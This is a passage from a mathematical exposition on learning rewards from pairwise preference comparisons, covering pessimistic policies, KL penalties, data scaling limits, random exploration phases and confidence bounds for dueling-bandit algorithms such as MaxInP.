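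This failure is consistent with the error bound. The weight on the bad feature is wrong by about 2.4, but only one comparison in n involves that feature, so the mistake adds only about 5.6/n to the average squared error. The greedy policy is still likely to choose an option whose reward is badly overestimated, because it picks the option with the highest estimate.

### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

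A pessimistic policy ranks answers by the lowest reward they could plausibly have. Zhu and colleagues take as their confidence set all weights whose weighted distance from θ̂ is at most f, the right-hand side of the error bound. Comparisons determine only gaps, so they measure each answer against a reference feature vector v. The lowest plausible gap for an answer with features φ is

(φ − v)ᵀθ̂ − f √((φ − v)ᵀW⁻¹(φ − v)).

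The last term penalizes poor coverage. Without v, the penalty could be very large for a feature that every answer shares and that no comparison tests, even though such a feature can't affect which answer is chosen.

Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π relative to v, and Ĵ(π) its lowest plausible value. If π* is the best policy and π̂ the pessimistic one, the loss is

[J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

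The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. The last bracket is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains the true weights. That leaves the first bracket, which is at most 2f√(xᵀW⁻¹x), where x is the best policy's average feature vector minus v.

The data therefore need to cover only the best policy, relative to v. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) presents this as a general advantage of lower confidence bounds. Maximizing the estimate instead of a lower bound requires good data on every policy under consideration, since estimation error could make any of them look best.

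In the four-option example, Zhu and colleagues use v = 0, which is also the feature vector of C. Only one comparison tests the bad feature, so the penalty on A and B contains a factor of about √n. This factor offsets the 1/√n shrinkage of f, so the penalty never fades, and it outweighs any reward the fit can assign. D has only the well-measured good feature, so its penalty fades. The pessimistic policy chooses C, at a loss of 0.1, until there are enough comparisons to establish that the good feature is good, and then it switches to D. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, its loss shrank towards zero while the greedy policy's did not.

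This success depends on the choice of v. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which in their example is B's. With B as the reference, A is well measured, while C and D carry the permanent penalty. The pessimistic policy would then recommend A or B and lose at least 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because D is poorly covered relative to B, which makes the bound on the loss large. The comparisons show that D beats C and that A beats B, but they give almost no information about how the two groups compare. The pessimistic policy therefore favours the reference group, which is the right choice only if that group contains the best option.

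### The matching lower bound

Let Λ be an upper bound on √(xᵀW⁻¹x), with λ = 0 and v = 0. A large Λ allows poor coverage of the best policy. The pessimistic policy's loss is at most of order (Λ/γ)√(d/n), ignoring the term for the confidence level. Zhu and colleagues prove that if d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least of order dΛ², every method has a loss of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem.

Their hard problem has d/3 equally likely prompts with three possible answers each. The first answer is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, by an amount η that is the same for every prompt, and the third is a baseline. For each prompt, only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons are between the first answer and the baseline, and the rest are between the second answer and the baseline. About 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons per prompt therefore give information about the first answer's reward. Detecting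 a difference of η takes on the order of 1/η² comparisons, so no method can reliably detect one smaller than about Λ√(d/n). A method that can't detect the difference must choose the worse answer on a constant fraction of prompts, losing η in reward each time.

Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and so does compensating for a doubling of Λ. The upper and lower bounds depend on n, d and Λ in the same way, but only the upper bound contains 1/γ. The lower bound uses a hard problem in which all the gaps are small, so it doesn't establish whether the 1/γ factor for saturated comparisons is unavoidable.

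### Pessimism and the KL penalty

Confidence sets are hard to compute for a neural network, so developers usually instead subtract from the reward a penalty for the KL divergence between the trained policy and a reference policy, typically the model before RLHF. Zhu and colleagues regard this as an approximate form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy's answers similar to those in the training data.

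Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with this penalty no further pessimism is necessary if the data cover the reference policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is the KL divergence divided by η, which here sets how weak the penalty is. The best policy for any estimated reward multiplies the reference probabilities by e raised to η times that reward and then rescales them to sum to 1. No answer's probability can change by more than a factor of e^η, so data that cover the reference policy also cover every policy the learner might choose. To come within ε of the best penalized value, it is enough to have

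6η e^(2η+1) · C₀ · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and C₀ measures how much rarer any pair of answers is in the data than under the reference policy.

The result depends on 1/ε rather than 1/ε² because the penalized objective is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the rewards lowers the objective by only about the square of that error. The result requires many more comparisons when the penalty is weak, because the factor 6ηe^(2η+1) rises from about 120 at η = 1 to 1.8 million at η = 5. It also doesn't fix the greedy policy's failure in the four-option example. If the reference policy ever produces D, C₀ is infinite, because nobody compared D with anything.

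Poor coverage still slows any learner whose pairs come from a fixed policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that the KL divergence from the best penalized policy to the learned one is, in the worst case, at least of order C₁/n once n is large enough. Here C₁ measures how poorly the sampled answers cover the features that matter under the best policy. In their worst-case example, the sampling policy strongly favours one answer, while the best policy uses all of them about equally. The other answers are sampled so rarely that C₁ is of order e^R, or about 150 for R = 5, where R limits the distance between the weights of the two policies.

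Other methods adjust the reward itself. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the pessimistic reward −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where β is the strength of the KL penalty and the average is over plausible rewards r. If those rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, this equals μ − s²/(2β), so β also sets the amount of pessimism, which needs no separate tuning. This method subtracts a multiple of the variance instead of the standard error used by the confidence-set method, so it penalizes small uncertainties less and large ones more.

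*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) instead gradually replaces the recorded answers with the model's own predicted probabilities during training, so that rarely seen comparisons change the reward only slightly. That alone wouldn't fix the four-option example. If training starts from a weight of zero and B beats C, the bad feature still gets a small positive weight, and a greedy policy still chooses A over D.

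### The most reward a finite budget can buy

The error bounds describe how closely a policy can approach the best one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far M comparisons can raise the average reward above that of a reference policy. In their model the possible answers have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation τ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and nobody knows the rewards when choosing the pairs. If the trained policy's average KL divergence from the reference is at most K, its gain is at most

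τ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K holds because the reference policy chooses answers without regard to their rewards, so favouring high-reward answers requires moving away from it. For any t > 0, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tτ²/2, and the best choice of t gives τ√(2K). The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no information about the rest. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum reward among the compared answers that suit the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. This argument applies to every method of fitting the reward, even when the labels have no noise.

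With p = 0.1, the limit set by the data is 3.9τ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.9τ for a million, so a hundredfold increase in data raises it by 27%. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the reference can't raise the limit, and with an imperfect reward model it may lower the true reward.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of pairs achieves a gain within a factor of √2 of the limit when K and p√(2M) are both large. They compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and rank the answers by their share of wins, which gives a gain of approximately τ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). This also holds for Bradley-Terry answers, although noisy labels may require many more comparisons before the approximation becomes accurate.

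The assumption that rewards are independent is strong. A linear reward model can predict the reward of an answer that nobody has compared, so the limit from M needn't apply to its gain. Aouad and colleagues tested whether the same growth appears in neural reward models, which also generalize. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. They then sampled up to 8,192 answers to each test prompt, selected the one with the highest fitted reward and recorded the best true reward over all sample sizes.

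For the smallest model and noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0% and was statistically indistinguishable from √(log M), although tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger models. The experiment clearly shows diminishing returns, but it increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so it can't show what would happen if labellers judged more pairs for the same prompts.

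## Starting with random comparisons to reach every direction

A fixed dataset may lack the comparisons that matter. An online learner can fill such gaps because it chooses each pair after seeing earlier answers. But most rules for choosing pairs rely on an estimate of the rewards, which the learner doesn't have at the start. Many online algorithms therefore begin by drawing pairs at random until the minimum eigenvalue of the design matrix V, λ_min(V), passes a threshold.

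### Why the first estimate can fail

If no comparison measures a direction, the estimated weights in that direction can be arbitrarily far off. With d features, fewer than d comparisons always leave at least one direction unmeasured.

Even when the comparisons span every direction, no finite estimate exists if some weights predict every answer correctly. This can happen when one option is much better than the other and wins every comparison. For example, four comparisons of the same two options, one unit apart on a single feature, give V = 4, but with a reward gap of 1, all four answers still agree 29% of the time.

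With more features, it is easier to fit every answer perfectly, which leaves no finite estimate. A counting theorem by Thomas Cover gives the probability of this when the true weights are zero and the answers are coin flips. With 10 features, the probability is 50% for 20 random comparisons, 3% for 30, and 0.05% for 40. It is higher when rewards differ, because the answers are more predictable.

### How many random comparisons are enough

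The matrix Chernoff inequality bounds the probability that random comparisons measure some direction much less than expected. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) traces it to work by Ahlswede and Winter and explains that such a bound is possible because a sum of many independent non-negative terms is rarely close to zero. Each comparison adds one such term to the measurement of every direction.

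Let the difference vectors zᵢ be independent draws from one distribution, with squared length at most R. Let Σ be the average of zzᵀ, so that the expected design matrix after n comparisons is nΣ, and let μ be its minimum eigenvalue. For any η > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(λ_min(V) ≤ t) ≤ e^(ηt) · E[e^(−ηλ_min(V))].

The quantity inside the expectation is the largest eigenvalue of e^(−ηV), so it is at most the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

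For ordinary numbers, the exponential of a sum is a product, and the expectation of a product of independent terms is the product of their expectations. Matrices generally don't commute, so this step fails for them. *Refined bounds for randomized experimental design* (2020) uses Lieb's theorem instead, which states that tr exp(A + log M) is a concave function of the positive definite matrix M. Applying it to one comparison at a time gives

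E[tr e^(−ηV)] ≤ tr exp(Σᵢ log E[e^(−ηzᵢzᵢᵀ)]).

It remains to bound the effect of a single comparison. The curve e^(−ηu) is convex, so between u = 0 and u = R it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. The eigenvalues of zzᵀ lie in that range. Therefore E[e^(−ηzzᵀ)] is at most I − gΣ, and hence at most e^(−gΣ), where g = (1 − e^(−ηR))/R. Summing over the comparisons bounds the trace by de^(−gμ). Setting t = (1 − ε)μ and choosing the best η gives the form in *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010):

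P(λ_min(V) ≤ (1 − ε)μ) ≤ d · [e^(−ε)/(1 − ε)^(1−ε)]^(μ/R).

For ε = 1/2, the right-hand side is about d · e^(−0.153μ/R).

Suppose there are 10 features and each pair consists of two independent random unit vectors. The squared length of a difference is at most 4, and Σ is 0.2 times the identity, so μ = 0.2n. The bound 10 · e^(−0.153 × 0.2n/4) falls to 0.05 when n is about 690. With 95% probability, λ_min(V) is then at least 69, half of the expected 138. If the algorithm only needs λ_min(V) to reach 1, the same inequality with a larger ε shows that about 130 comparisons are enough.

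These figures are conservative. Under a standard approximation from random matrix theory, the typical minimum eigenvalue is about 107 after 690 comparisons, and it reaches half the expected value after about 120.

If one direction has 100 times less variance than the others, μ falls to 0.002n and the bound requires about 69,000 comparisons. If every pair differs slightly on the weak feature, perhaps only because of its units, rescaling the feature shows that 690 comparisons are still enough to reach half the expected eigenvalue, although that half is now only 0.69. If instead one pair in a hundred differs on the feature by a normal amount and the rest don't differ at all, a short random phase may miss the feature almost entirely. In both cases, reaching a fixed eigenvalue such as 69 takes about 100 times as many comparisons as before.

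The length of the random phase in published algorithms depends on the inequality used to calculate it. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, draw random pairs until λ_min(V) is at least 1. Their formula for the length of this phase grows as d/λ_min(Σ)², so a direction with 100 times less variance can make the phase 10,000 times longer. For random unit vectors, λ_min(Σ) is 2/d, so their formula gives a length of order d³, while the Chernoff bound gives order d log d.

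### What a much larger eigenvalue guarantees

A minimum eigenvalue of 1 makes V invertible, but the estimate may still be poor. Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove what a much larger one guarantees. Their learner tries one option per round instead of two, but the likelihood is the same once difference vectors replace the features. Suppose that these vectors have length at most 1 and that nobody used the answers to choose the pairs. Let κ be one over the smallest slope for any weights within distance 1 of the true ones. For yes-or-no answers, the theorem's condition is

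λ_min(V) ≥ 8κ⁴(d² + log(1/δ)).

If it holds, then for any direction x fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

|xᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ 1.5κ √log(1/δ) · √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

This error bound doesn't contain d. The weighted-norm bound for fixed datasets covers all directions at once, so applying it to a single direction gives an extra factor of √d.

The powers of d and κ in the condition come from the curvature of the loss. Let Z be the gradient noise, Δ the error in the weights, H the information matrix at the true weights and E the change in that matrix between the true weights and the estimate. Then Z = (H + E)Δ, and therefore

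xᵀΔ = xᵀH⁻¹Z − xᵀH⁻¹E(H + E)⁻¹Z.

The first term is a weighted sum of independent noise in one direction, so its size doesn't depend on d. The second term is small only if E is small compared with H. An initial bound on the length of Δ is proportional to κ√(d/λ_min(V)), and dividing by the curvature of H contributes another κ, so the relative change in curvature is at most of order κ²√(d/λ_min(V)). This change multiplies the noise over all directions, which contributes another √d. This bound on the second term is no larger than a constant times the first term only if λ_min(V) is at least of order κ⁴d².

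Meeting this condition can take a very large number of random comparisons. In the example with 10 features, if the option vectors are halved so that differences have length at most 1, and the true weights have length 1, gaps can reach 2 within the allowed neighbourhood, so κ is 9.5. For 95% confidence, λ_min(V) must then be about 6.9 million, which takes about 137 million random comparisons. By the error formula alone, 1.7 million would be enough to determine each weight to within 0.1, but the theorem doesn't apply until the condition is met. Later analyses have weaker conditions.

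Li and colleagues use the theorem in an algorithm that chooses options at random for √(dT) of its T rounds, which is about 3,200 out of a million when there are 10 features. It then sorts rounds into groups so that the answers within each group are independent given the options. With K options per round, its regret is of order √(dT log K) up to logarithmic factors. Their simpler algorithm, which needs only λ_min(V) ≥ 1, has a regret bound of order d√T. The √(dT log K) rate applies once T is large enough for the random phase to satisfy the eigenvalue condition. The theorem gives this minimum T as order κ⁴d³, but requiring √(dT) to exceed κ⁴d² gives κ⁸d³.

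### Regularization instead of a random phase

Adding (λ/2)θᵀθ to the loss also guarantees exactly one finite estimate. It adds λI to the loss's curvature, and algorithms correspondingly use V + λI in place of V. The minimum eigenvalue is then at least λ even before the first comparison.

The cost is a bias towards zero. Setting the gradient of the new loss to zero gives

(H̄ + λI)(θ̂ − θ*) = Z − λθ*,

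where H̄ is the information matrix with each slope averaged between the true and estimated weights. The bias is therefore −λ(H̄ + λI)⁻¹θ*. Along an eigenvector of H̄ with eigenvalue h, the penalty removes a fraction λ/(h + λ) of the true weight. After the 690 random comparisons, with slopes near 1/4, h is at least about 17. With λ = 1, the penalty removes at most 5.5% of any weight, so a weight of 1 loses at most 0.055, compared with a standard error of up to 0.24. If nobody has measured a direction, h is zero and the penalty removes the whole weight.

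The bias has length at most √λ·S in the norm weighted by H̄ + λI, where S limits the length of θ*. The same term appears in the standard confidence set for linear bandits, online problems with noisy numerical rewards. Fan, Tan and Wei (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB*, give its radius as

s√(d log((1 + TL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S,

where s measures the noise and L limits the length of the features. Dividing the radius by √λ gives the half-width of the set in an unmeasured direction. A smaller λ reduces the bias but widens the set in that direction.

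The wide set shows where the learner's estimate is unreliable, so regularization works well when the algorithm chooses uncertain pairs. The linear algorithm of Deb and colleagues starts from V = λI and has no random phase. But regularization can't replace the eigenvalue condition of Li and colleagues, because a λ in the millions would satisfy the inequality but shrink all the weights almost to zero until there were millions of comparisons.

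### Random choices that stay useful

The random phase has an additional purpose in ROAM, an algorithm for recommender systems introduced in *Recycling History* (Sankagiri, Etesami and colleagues, 2025). In each round, ROAM recommends one item, such as a film. After watching it, the user compares it with a film from an earlier round. Only the new film adds to the regret, because the earlier film's regret has already been counted.

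During the random phase, ROAM recommends a random item and asks the user to compare it with the previous one. Consecutive difference vectors share an item, so they aren't independent, but taking every second vector gives an independent set. Sankagiri and colleagues apply a matrix concentration inequality to that set; the remaining comparisons cannot lower the minimum eigenvalue. If item vectors have length at most r, a phase of order (r²/λ_min(Σ)) · log(d/δ) rounds is enough for λ_min(V) ≥ 1. This length grows with 1/λ_min(Σ), while the length in Saha and Gopalan's formula grows with its square.

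ROAM then recommends the item with the highest estimated reward and pairs it with whichever past item makes the reward gap least certain. This works only if the past items are diverse. The analysis calls a history β-rich if, for any two possible items and any weighted norm, the distance between them is at most β times the distance from the first to some past item. The random phase makes β at most 8r/√λ_min(Σ) with high probability. The history stays this rich because ROAM never discards items. The resulting regret bound is of order

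(κr/√λ_min(Σ)) · d√T · log(T/(dδ)).

In simulations with five features, 1,000 candidate items per round and 1,000 rounds, a random phase of 25 rounds worked best of those tested. Regret rose steadily as the phase grew to 100 rounds, because the extra random items improved neither the estimate nor the choice of comparisons. For unit vectors, the Chernoff bound would guarantee λ_min(V) ≥ 1 only after about 110 rounds, so the proof again requires more exploration than the task did. Without a random phase, regret was large even with the best regularization tried, λ = 0.1. ROAM picks its new items greedily, and regularization alone does not make it build a varied history.

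### How measurement slows down after the random phase

Random pairs add to every direction of V at a constant rate. As a learner improves, it stops choosing poor options, including those that would measure the remaining directions. In an ordinary bandit problem, where V sums the features of single options, the learner still measures the direction of the best option in every round. In a duel, the difference between the two options' features shrinks as both approach the best, so each comparison adds less to V.

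If the set of options is fixed and all but one are at least g worse than the best, every round with a non-zero difference vector has an average regret of at least g/2. A learner with total regret R_T therefore makes at most 2R_T/g informative comparisons.

A similar limit applies to a continuous set. Suppose the options are all the points on a unit sphere and θ* has length 1, so θ* is itself the best option. An option with regret ρ lies at squared distance 2ρ from the best, so the squared length of a difference vector is at most eight times the average regret of its two options. The eigenvalues of V therefore sum to at most 8R_T. If the regret is √T, the sum after a million rounds is at most 8,000, compared with about 2 million for random pairs.

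Theorems on how fast the minimum eigenvalue must grow assume ordinary linear bandits with numerical rewards. Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets*, cite a result by Lattimore and Szepesvári for options separated by fixed gaps. Under any algorithm with very low regret, the minimum eigenvalue of the expected design matrix eventually grows at least as fast as log n. Banerjee and colleagues prove growth of at least √n under three assumptions:

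- The options form a surface that is shaped like part of an ellipsoid around a single best option.
- The noise in the rewards is Gaussian.
- The algorithm's expected regret is at most of order √n, up to logarithmic factors.

The result is about the expected matrix and holds for every n above some finite value. The version for a single run needs a further technical assumption.

The proof changes the true weights by a small amount α in the least-measured direction. On a curved surface, this moves the best option. An algorithm with regret of order √n must spend most rounds on options whose reward is within about 1/√n of the best. These options lie within about n^(−1/4) of the best one, so an α of that order is enough to ensure that the near-best options for the old and new weights don't overlap. The algorithm must then behave differently in the two cases, which requires data that can distinguish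 them. The amount of such data is α²λ_min/2, so λ_min must be at least of order 1/α², or √n. If the options are separated, a small change in the weights leaves the best option unchanged, and the argument doesn't apply.

Fan and colleagues determine exactly how fast the eigenvalues grow under LinUCB, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible reward. They assume that the options fill the unit ball and that the true weights θ* have length 1. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue converges to θ*, and all the other eigenvalues grow as √T. The error in the weights therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for independently sampled data.

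These results change for duels because the component of a difference vector along θ* is the reward gap between the two options, which is at most twice the average regret of the round. If that regret is 1/(2√t) in round t, the total over a million rounds is about 1,000, but those rounds add at most about 14 to the measurement of the θ* direction. In the example with 10 features, 690 random comparisons guarantee 69. This direction determines the overall scale of the rewards. A learner can find the best option without knowing that scale, but a reward model isn't accurate unless the scale is right, so data from a low-regret learner can be a poor basis for one.

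Li and colleagues note that λ_min(V) can grow faster when the available options change. If the best option varies from round to round and its features cover every direction over time, an ordinary bandit algorithm keeps measuring every direction, and λ_min(V) grows in proportion to t. They present this as a heuristic and cite an example from time-series analysis where the growth is only logarithmic. The heuristic also fails when the algorithm duels the best option against itself, because such duels add nothing to V.

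### When a long exploration phase is the best possible

Random phases are usually short compared with the whole run, because careful choices soon add less regret and become more useful than random ones. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem where the regret from each exploratory comparison never shrinks. The Borda score B(i) of an option is its probability of beating an opponent drawn uniformly from all the options. Borda regret adds up 2B(i*) − B(i) − B(j) over the rounds, where i* has the highest score and i and j are the options compared. This definition makes sense even when preferences contain cycles, so the paper's model gives each pair its own features and doesn't assume that each option has a reward.

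The hard problem has 2^d good options and 2^d bad ones. When two good options or two bad options are compared, each wins with probability 1/2. A good option beats any bad option with probability 3/4 plus a small amount that depends on the good option's features and hidden weights. Good options therefore have Borda scores that are near 5/8 but differ slightly, and bad options have a score of 3/8. Comparing two good options gives no information about which has the higher score. That information comes only from comparing a good option with a bad one, which adds at least 1/4 to the regret each time.

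Suppose that the learner makes N such comparisons and then commits to the option that looks best. Exploration costs about N/4, and the remaining error in the scores is of order d/√N in the worst case, so the total regret is of order

N + Td/√N.

The best N is of order (dT)^(2/3), which makes the regret of the same order. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Their algorithm achieves it up to logarithmic factors and a factor of κ. It begins with a short random phase to make V invertible, then follows a fixed plan, computed from the features, that minimizes the largest uncertainty over all pairs. For the rest of the run, it compares the estimated winner with itself.

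This long exploration phase isn't necessary under the Bradley-Terry model with features for each option. In that model, the option with the highest reward also has the highest Borda score, and the difference in Borda score between two options is at most a quarter of their difference in reward. An algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as √T therefore has Borda regret that grows no faster than √T. The algorithm can avoid bad options because comparing two good ones directly measures the gap between them.

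## Picking the promising pair that is least certain

Once V is invertible, after a random phase or through regularization, an online learner has to decide which pair to show next. Saha and Gopalan's Maximum-Informative-Pair algorithm (MaxInP) shows the most uncertain pair among the options that could still be the best. Limiting the choice to these options matters because a learner that always shows the most uncertain pair overall learns quickly but keeps showing bad options. The algorithm still chooses by uncertainty because a learner that always shows the two options with the highest estimates may never correct an estimate that is too low.

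They study a contextual dueling bandit, in which every round brings a new set of options with known features, such as several candidate answers to a new prompt. Each round has three steps:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood to all earlier answers.
2. Keep an option x only if (x − y)ᵀθ̂ + ηw(x, y) > 0 for every other option y, where w(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀV⁻¹(x − y)).
3. Show the two remaining options with the largest w.

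The width of a pair, w, is large when earlier comparisons give little information about the difference between the two options. When all slopes are near 1/4, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 2w. The confidence radius η sets how much uncertainty counts in an option's favour. Step 2 is optimistic because it discards x only if some other option beats it even under the plausible weights most favourable to x.

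### Three rounds by hand

Suppose answers differ in accuracy and tone. In the random phase, 16 pairs differed only in accuracy, by one unit, and the more accurate answer won 12 times. Another four pairs differed only in tone, by one unit, and the friendlier answer won twice. The estimated weights are log 3 ≈ 1.10 for accuracy and 0 for tone. V is diagonal, with entries 16 and 4, so a pair that differs by a in accuracy and b in tone has width √(a²/16 + b²/4). Let η be 2.

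| Round | Options (accuracy, tone) | Discarded | Pair shown | Width | Winner | Weights afterwards | det V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | – | 1.10, 0 | 64 |
| 1 | A (1, 0), B (0.5, 1), C (0, 0) | C | A and B | 0.52 | B | 1.02, 0.51 | 81 |
| 2 | D (1, 0), E (0, 1), F (0.5, 0.5) | none | D and E | 0.50 | D | 1.10, 0.27 | 101.25 |
| 3 | G (1, 0), H (0, 0) | H | G and G | 0 | – | 1.10, 0.27 | 101.25 |

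In round 1, A leads C by an estimated 1.10. The width for this pair is 0.25, so the benefit of the doubt is 0.5. This is less than A's lead, so the learner discards C. A leads B by 0.55, but the benefit of the doubt is 1.03 because these two differ in tone, which few comparisons have tested. This is more than A's lead, so the learner keeps B. B then wins the duel, and this one answer moves the weight on tone from 0 to 0.51.

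In round 2, D and F have the highest estimates, but the learner shows D and E because the pair of D and F has half the width of D and E and would provide only a quarter as much new information. If the estimates are right, choosing E instead of F raises the round's regret from 0.13 to 0.25.

In round 3, the two answers differ only in accuracy. The learner is confident that G is better, and comparing G with itself adds no regret and needs no label.

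The radius in the theorem is far larger than 2. For two features, 1,000 rounds and a 5% failure probability for the confidence set, it can be as high as 89. At that radius, the learner would discard nothing in any of these rounds.

### Why the proof for fixed data fails

The error bound for a fixed dataset relies on noise terms that stay independent once the list of pairs is known. An online learner's list contains information about the answers, so this independence can fail. Suppose two options are tied and a learner compares them until the first one loses. If the list has three comparisons, the answers must have been win, win, loss. Over many runs, the first option's share of wins averages 31%, although it has a 50% chance of winning each comparison.

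A weaker property still holds. Let εₜ = yₜ − σ(zₜᵀθ*) be the noise in answer t. Before the answer arrives, its expected noise is zero, whatever has happened so far and whichever pair the learner has picked. The running total of the noise is therefore a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. In the example with the tied options, the number of wins minus half the number of duels averages zero. The share of wins is biased because computing it means dividing by the number of duels, which depends on the answers.

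Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, sorts rounds into groups to restore independence, as Li and colleagues did for ordinary bandits. MaxInP uses every answer in a single fit, so its proof has to work with the martingale.

### A bound on the noise at every round

The replacement is the self-normalized martingale bound, which Li and colleagues credit to a 2011 paper on linear bandits by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári. Deb and colleagues give a complete proof for duels, using a regularized estimate. Let Zₜ be the sum of εₛzₛ over the rounds before t, and let Vₜ = λI + Σ zₛzₛᵀ over the same rounds. The theorem bounds √(ZₜᵀVₜ⁻¹Zₜ), which measures the noise in each direction relative to the amount of data there.

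Take any fixed vector u and define

Mₜ(u) = exp(uᵀZₜ − uᵀ(Vₜ − λI)u/8).

Each new answer multiplies Mₜ(u) by exp(εₜuᵀzₜ − (uᵀzₜ)²/8). The noise εₜ has mean zero and takes two values that are one unit apart, so the expected multiplier is at most 1. Mₜ(u) starts at 1 and never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale.

A single u tests the noise in only one direction, and nobody knows in advance in which direction the noise will be largest. The proof therefore averages Mₜ(u) over a normal distribution of u with mean zero and covariance (4/λ)I. The average is still a supermartingale that starts at 1, and the integral has a closed form:

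M̄ₜ = √(det(λI)/det Vₜ) · exp(2ZₜᵀVₜ⁻¹Zₜ).

Now stop the process in the first round where M̄ₜ reaches 1/δ, or at the end if it never does. Its expected value at that moment is still at most 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and in all rounds at once,

ZₜᵀVₜ⁻¹Zₜ ≤ ¼[log(det Vₜ/det(λI)) + 2 log(1/δ)].

The bound must hold for all rounds simultaneously because the learner uses its confidence set in every round, and the answers determine which rounds matter most. The stopping argument proves such a bound without assigning a separate failure probability to each round.

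The log-determinant replaces the number of features d in the bound for fixed data. If features have length at most L, the eigenvalues of V after T rounds sum to at most λd + 4TL². Their product is largest when they are equal, so the log-determinant is at most

D = d log(1 + 4TL²/(λd)).

For 10 features, a million rounds and λ = L = 1, D is 129. At 95% confidence, the limit on √(ZᵀV⁻¹Z) is about 2.2 times as large as for a fixed dataset, a modest increase given that the learner can choose every pair after seeing the earlier answers. The actual log-determinant, which the learner can compute, may be much smaller than D if the learner mostly compares similar options.

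### The step that introduces κ

The bound on the noise doesn't contain κ, which enters when the proof converts noise into an error in the weights. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ* and let H̄ be the information matrix with each slope averaged between the true and estimated weights. Deb and colleagues choose θ̂ from a known convex set that contains θ*. Because θ̂ is the best fit in that set,

Δᵀ(H̄ + λI)Δ ≤ Δᵀ(Z − λθ*).

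The next step replaces every slope in H̄ by the smallest possible one, 1/κ. This makes the left-hand side at least ΔᵀVΔ/κ. If S limits the length of θ*, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the right-hand side to √(ΔᵀVΔ) · (√(ZᵀV⁻¹Z) + √λ·S). Dividing by √(ΔᵀVΔ)/κ gives

√(ΔᵀVΔ) ≤ κ(√(ZᵀV⁻¹Z) + √λ·S).

The whole confidence radius is therefore proportional to κ, even if every pair the learner showed was nearly tied, with a slope of almost 1/4. Like the bound for fixed datasets, this bound combines the smallest possible curvature with a noise limit that assumes the largest possible variance.

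Saha and Gopalan's radius has the same multiplier, written as 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope. They take their error bound for the unregularized estimate from the literature on generalized linear bandits. In *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Di, Jin and colleagues (2023) report that a step in that literature's analysis of maximum likelihood is not rigorous, and they repair it with Brouwer's invariance of domain, a theorem from topology. The proof above for the regularized estimate needs only convexity.

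### How often a learner can be very uncertain

The other ingredient is the elliptical potential lemma, which limits the total width of the pairs a learner can show. The lemma is deterministic and holds for any sequence of pairs. Showing a pair of width wₜ multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + wₜ². In round 1 above, the squared width was 17/64, so the determinant rose from 64 to 81. For a fixed radius, the area of the confidence ellipse is proportional to 1/√(det V), so this comparison shrank the area by a ninth.

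Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since log(1 + w²) is at least half of w² or half of 1, whichever is smaller,

Σ min(1, wₜ²) ≤ 2 log(det V_{T+1}/det(λI)) ≤ 2D.

With 10 features and a million rounds, the limit 2D is 258. So however a learner chooses pairs, it can show one wider than 0.1 in at most 25,800 rounds, or 2.6%. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the widths, each capped at 1, is at most √(2TD).

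### Regret of order κd√T

Let β be the confidence radius for the weights, and suppose that the confidence set contains the true weights in every round. Then the estimated gap between any two options is wrong by at most β times the pair's width. With η = β, the learner never discards the best option x*, because its estimated lead over any other option, plus β times the pair's width, is at least its true lead, which is never negative.

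Now take any option x that survives step 2. Its estimated deficit to x* is at most βw(x*, x), and the estimate is wrong by at most the same amount, so x is worse than x* by at most 2βw(x*, x). Both options were available for the final choice, and the learner chose the widest pair, so w(x*, x) is at most the width wₜ of the pair it showed. This holds for both options shown, which gives

regret in round t ≤ 2βwₜ.

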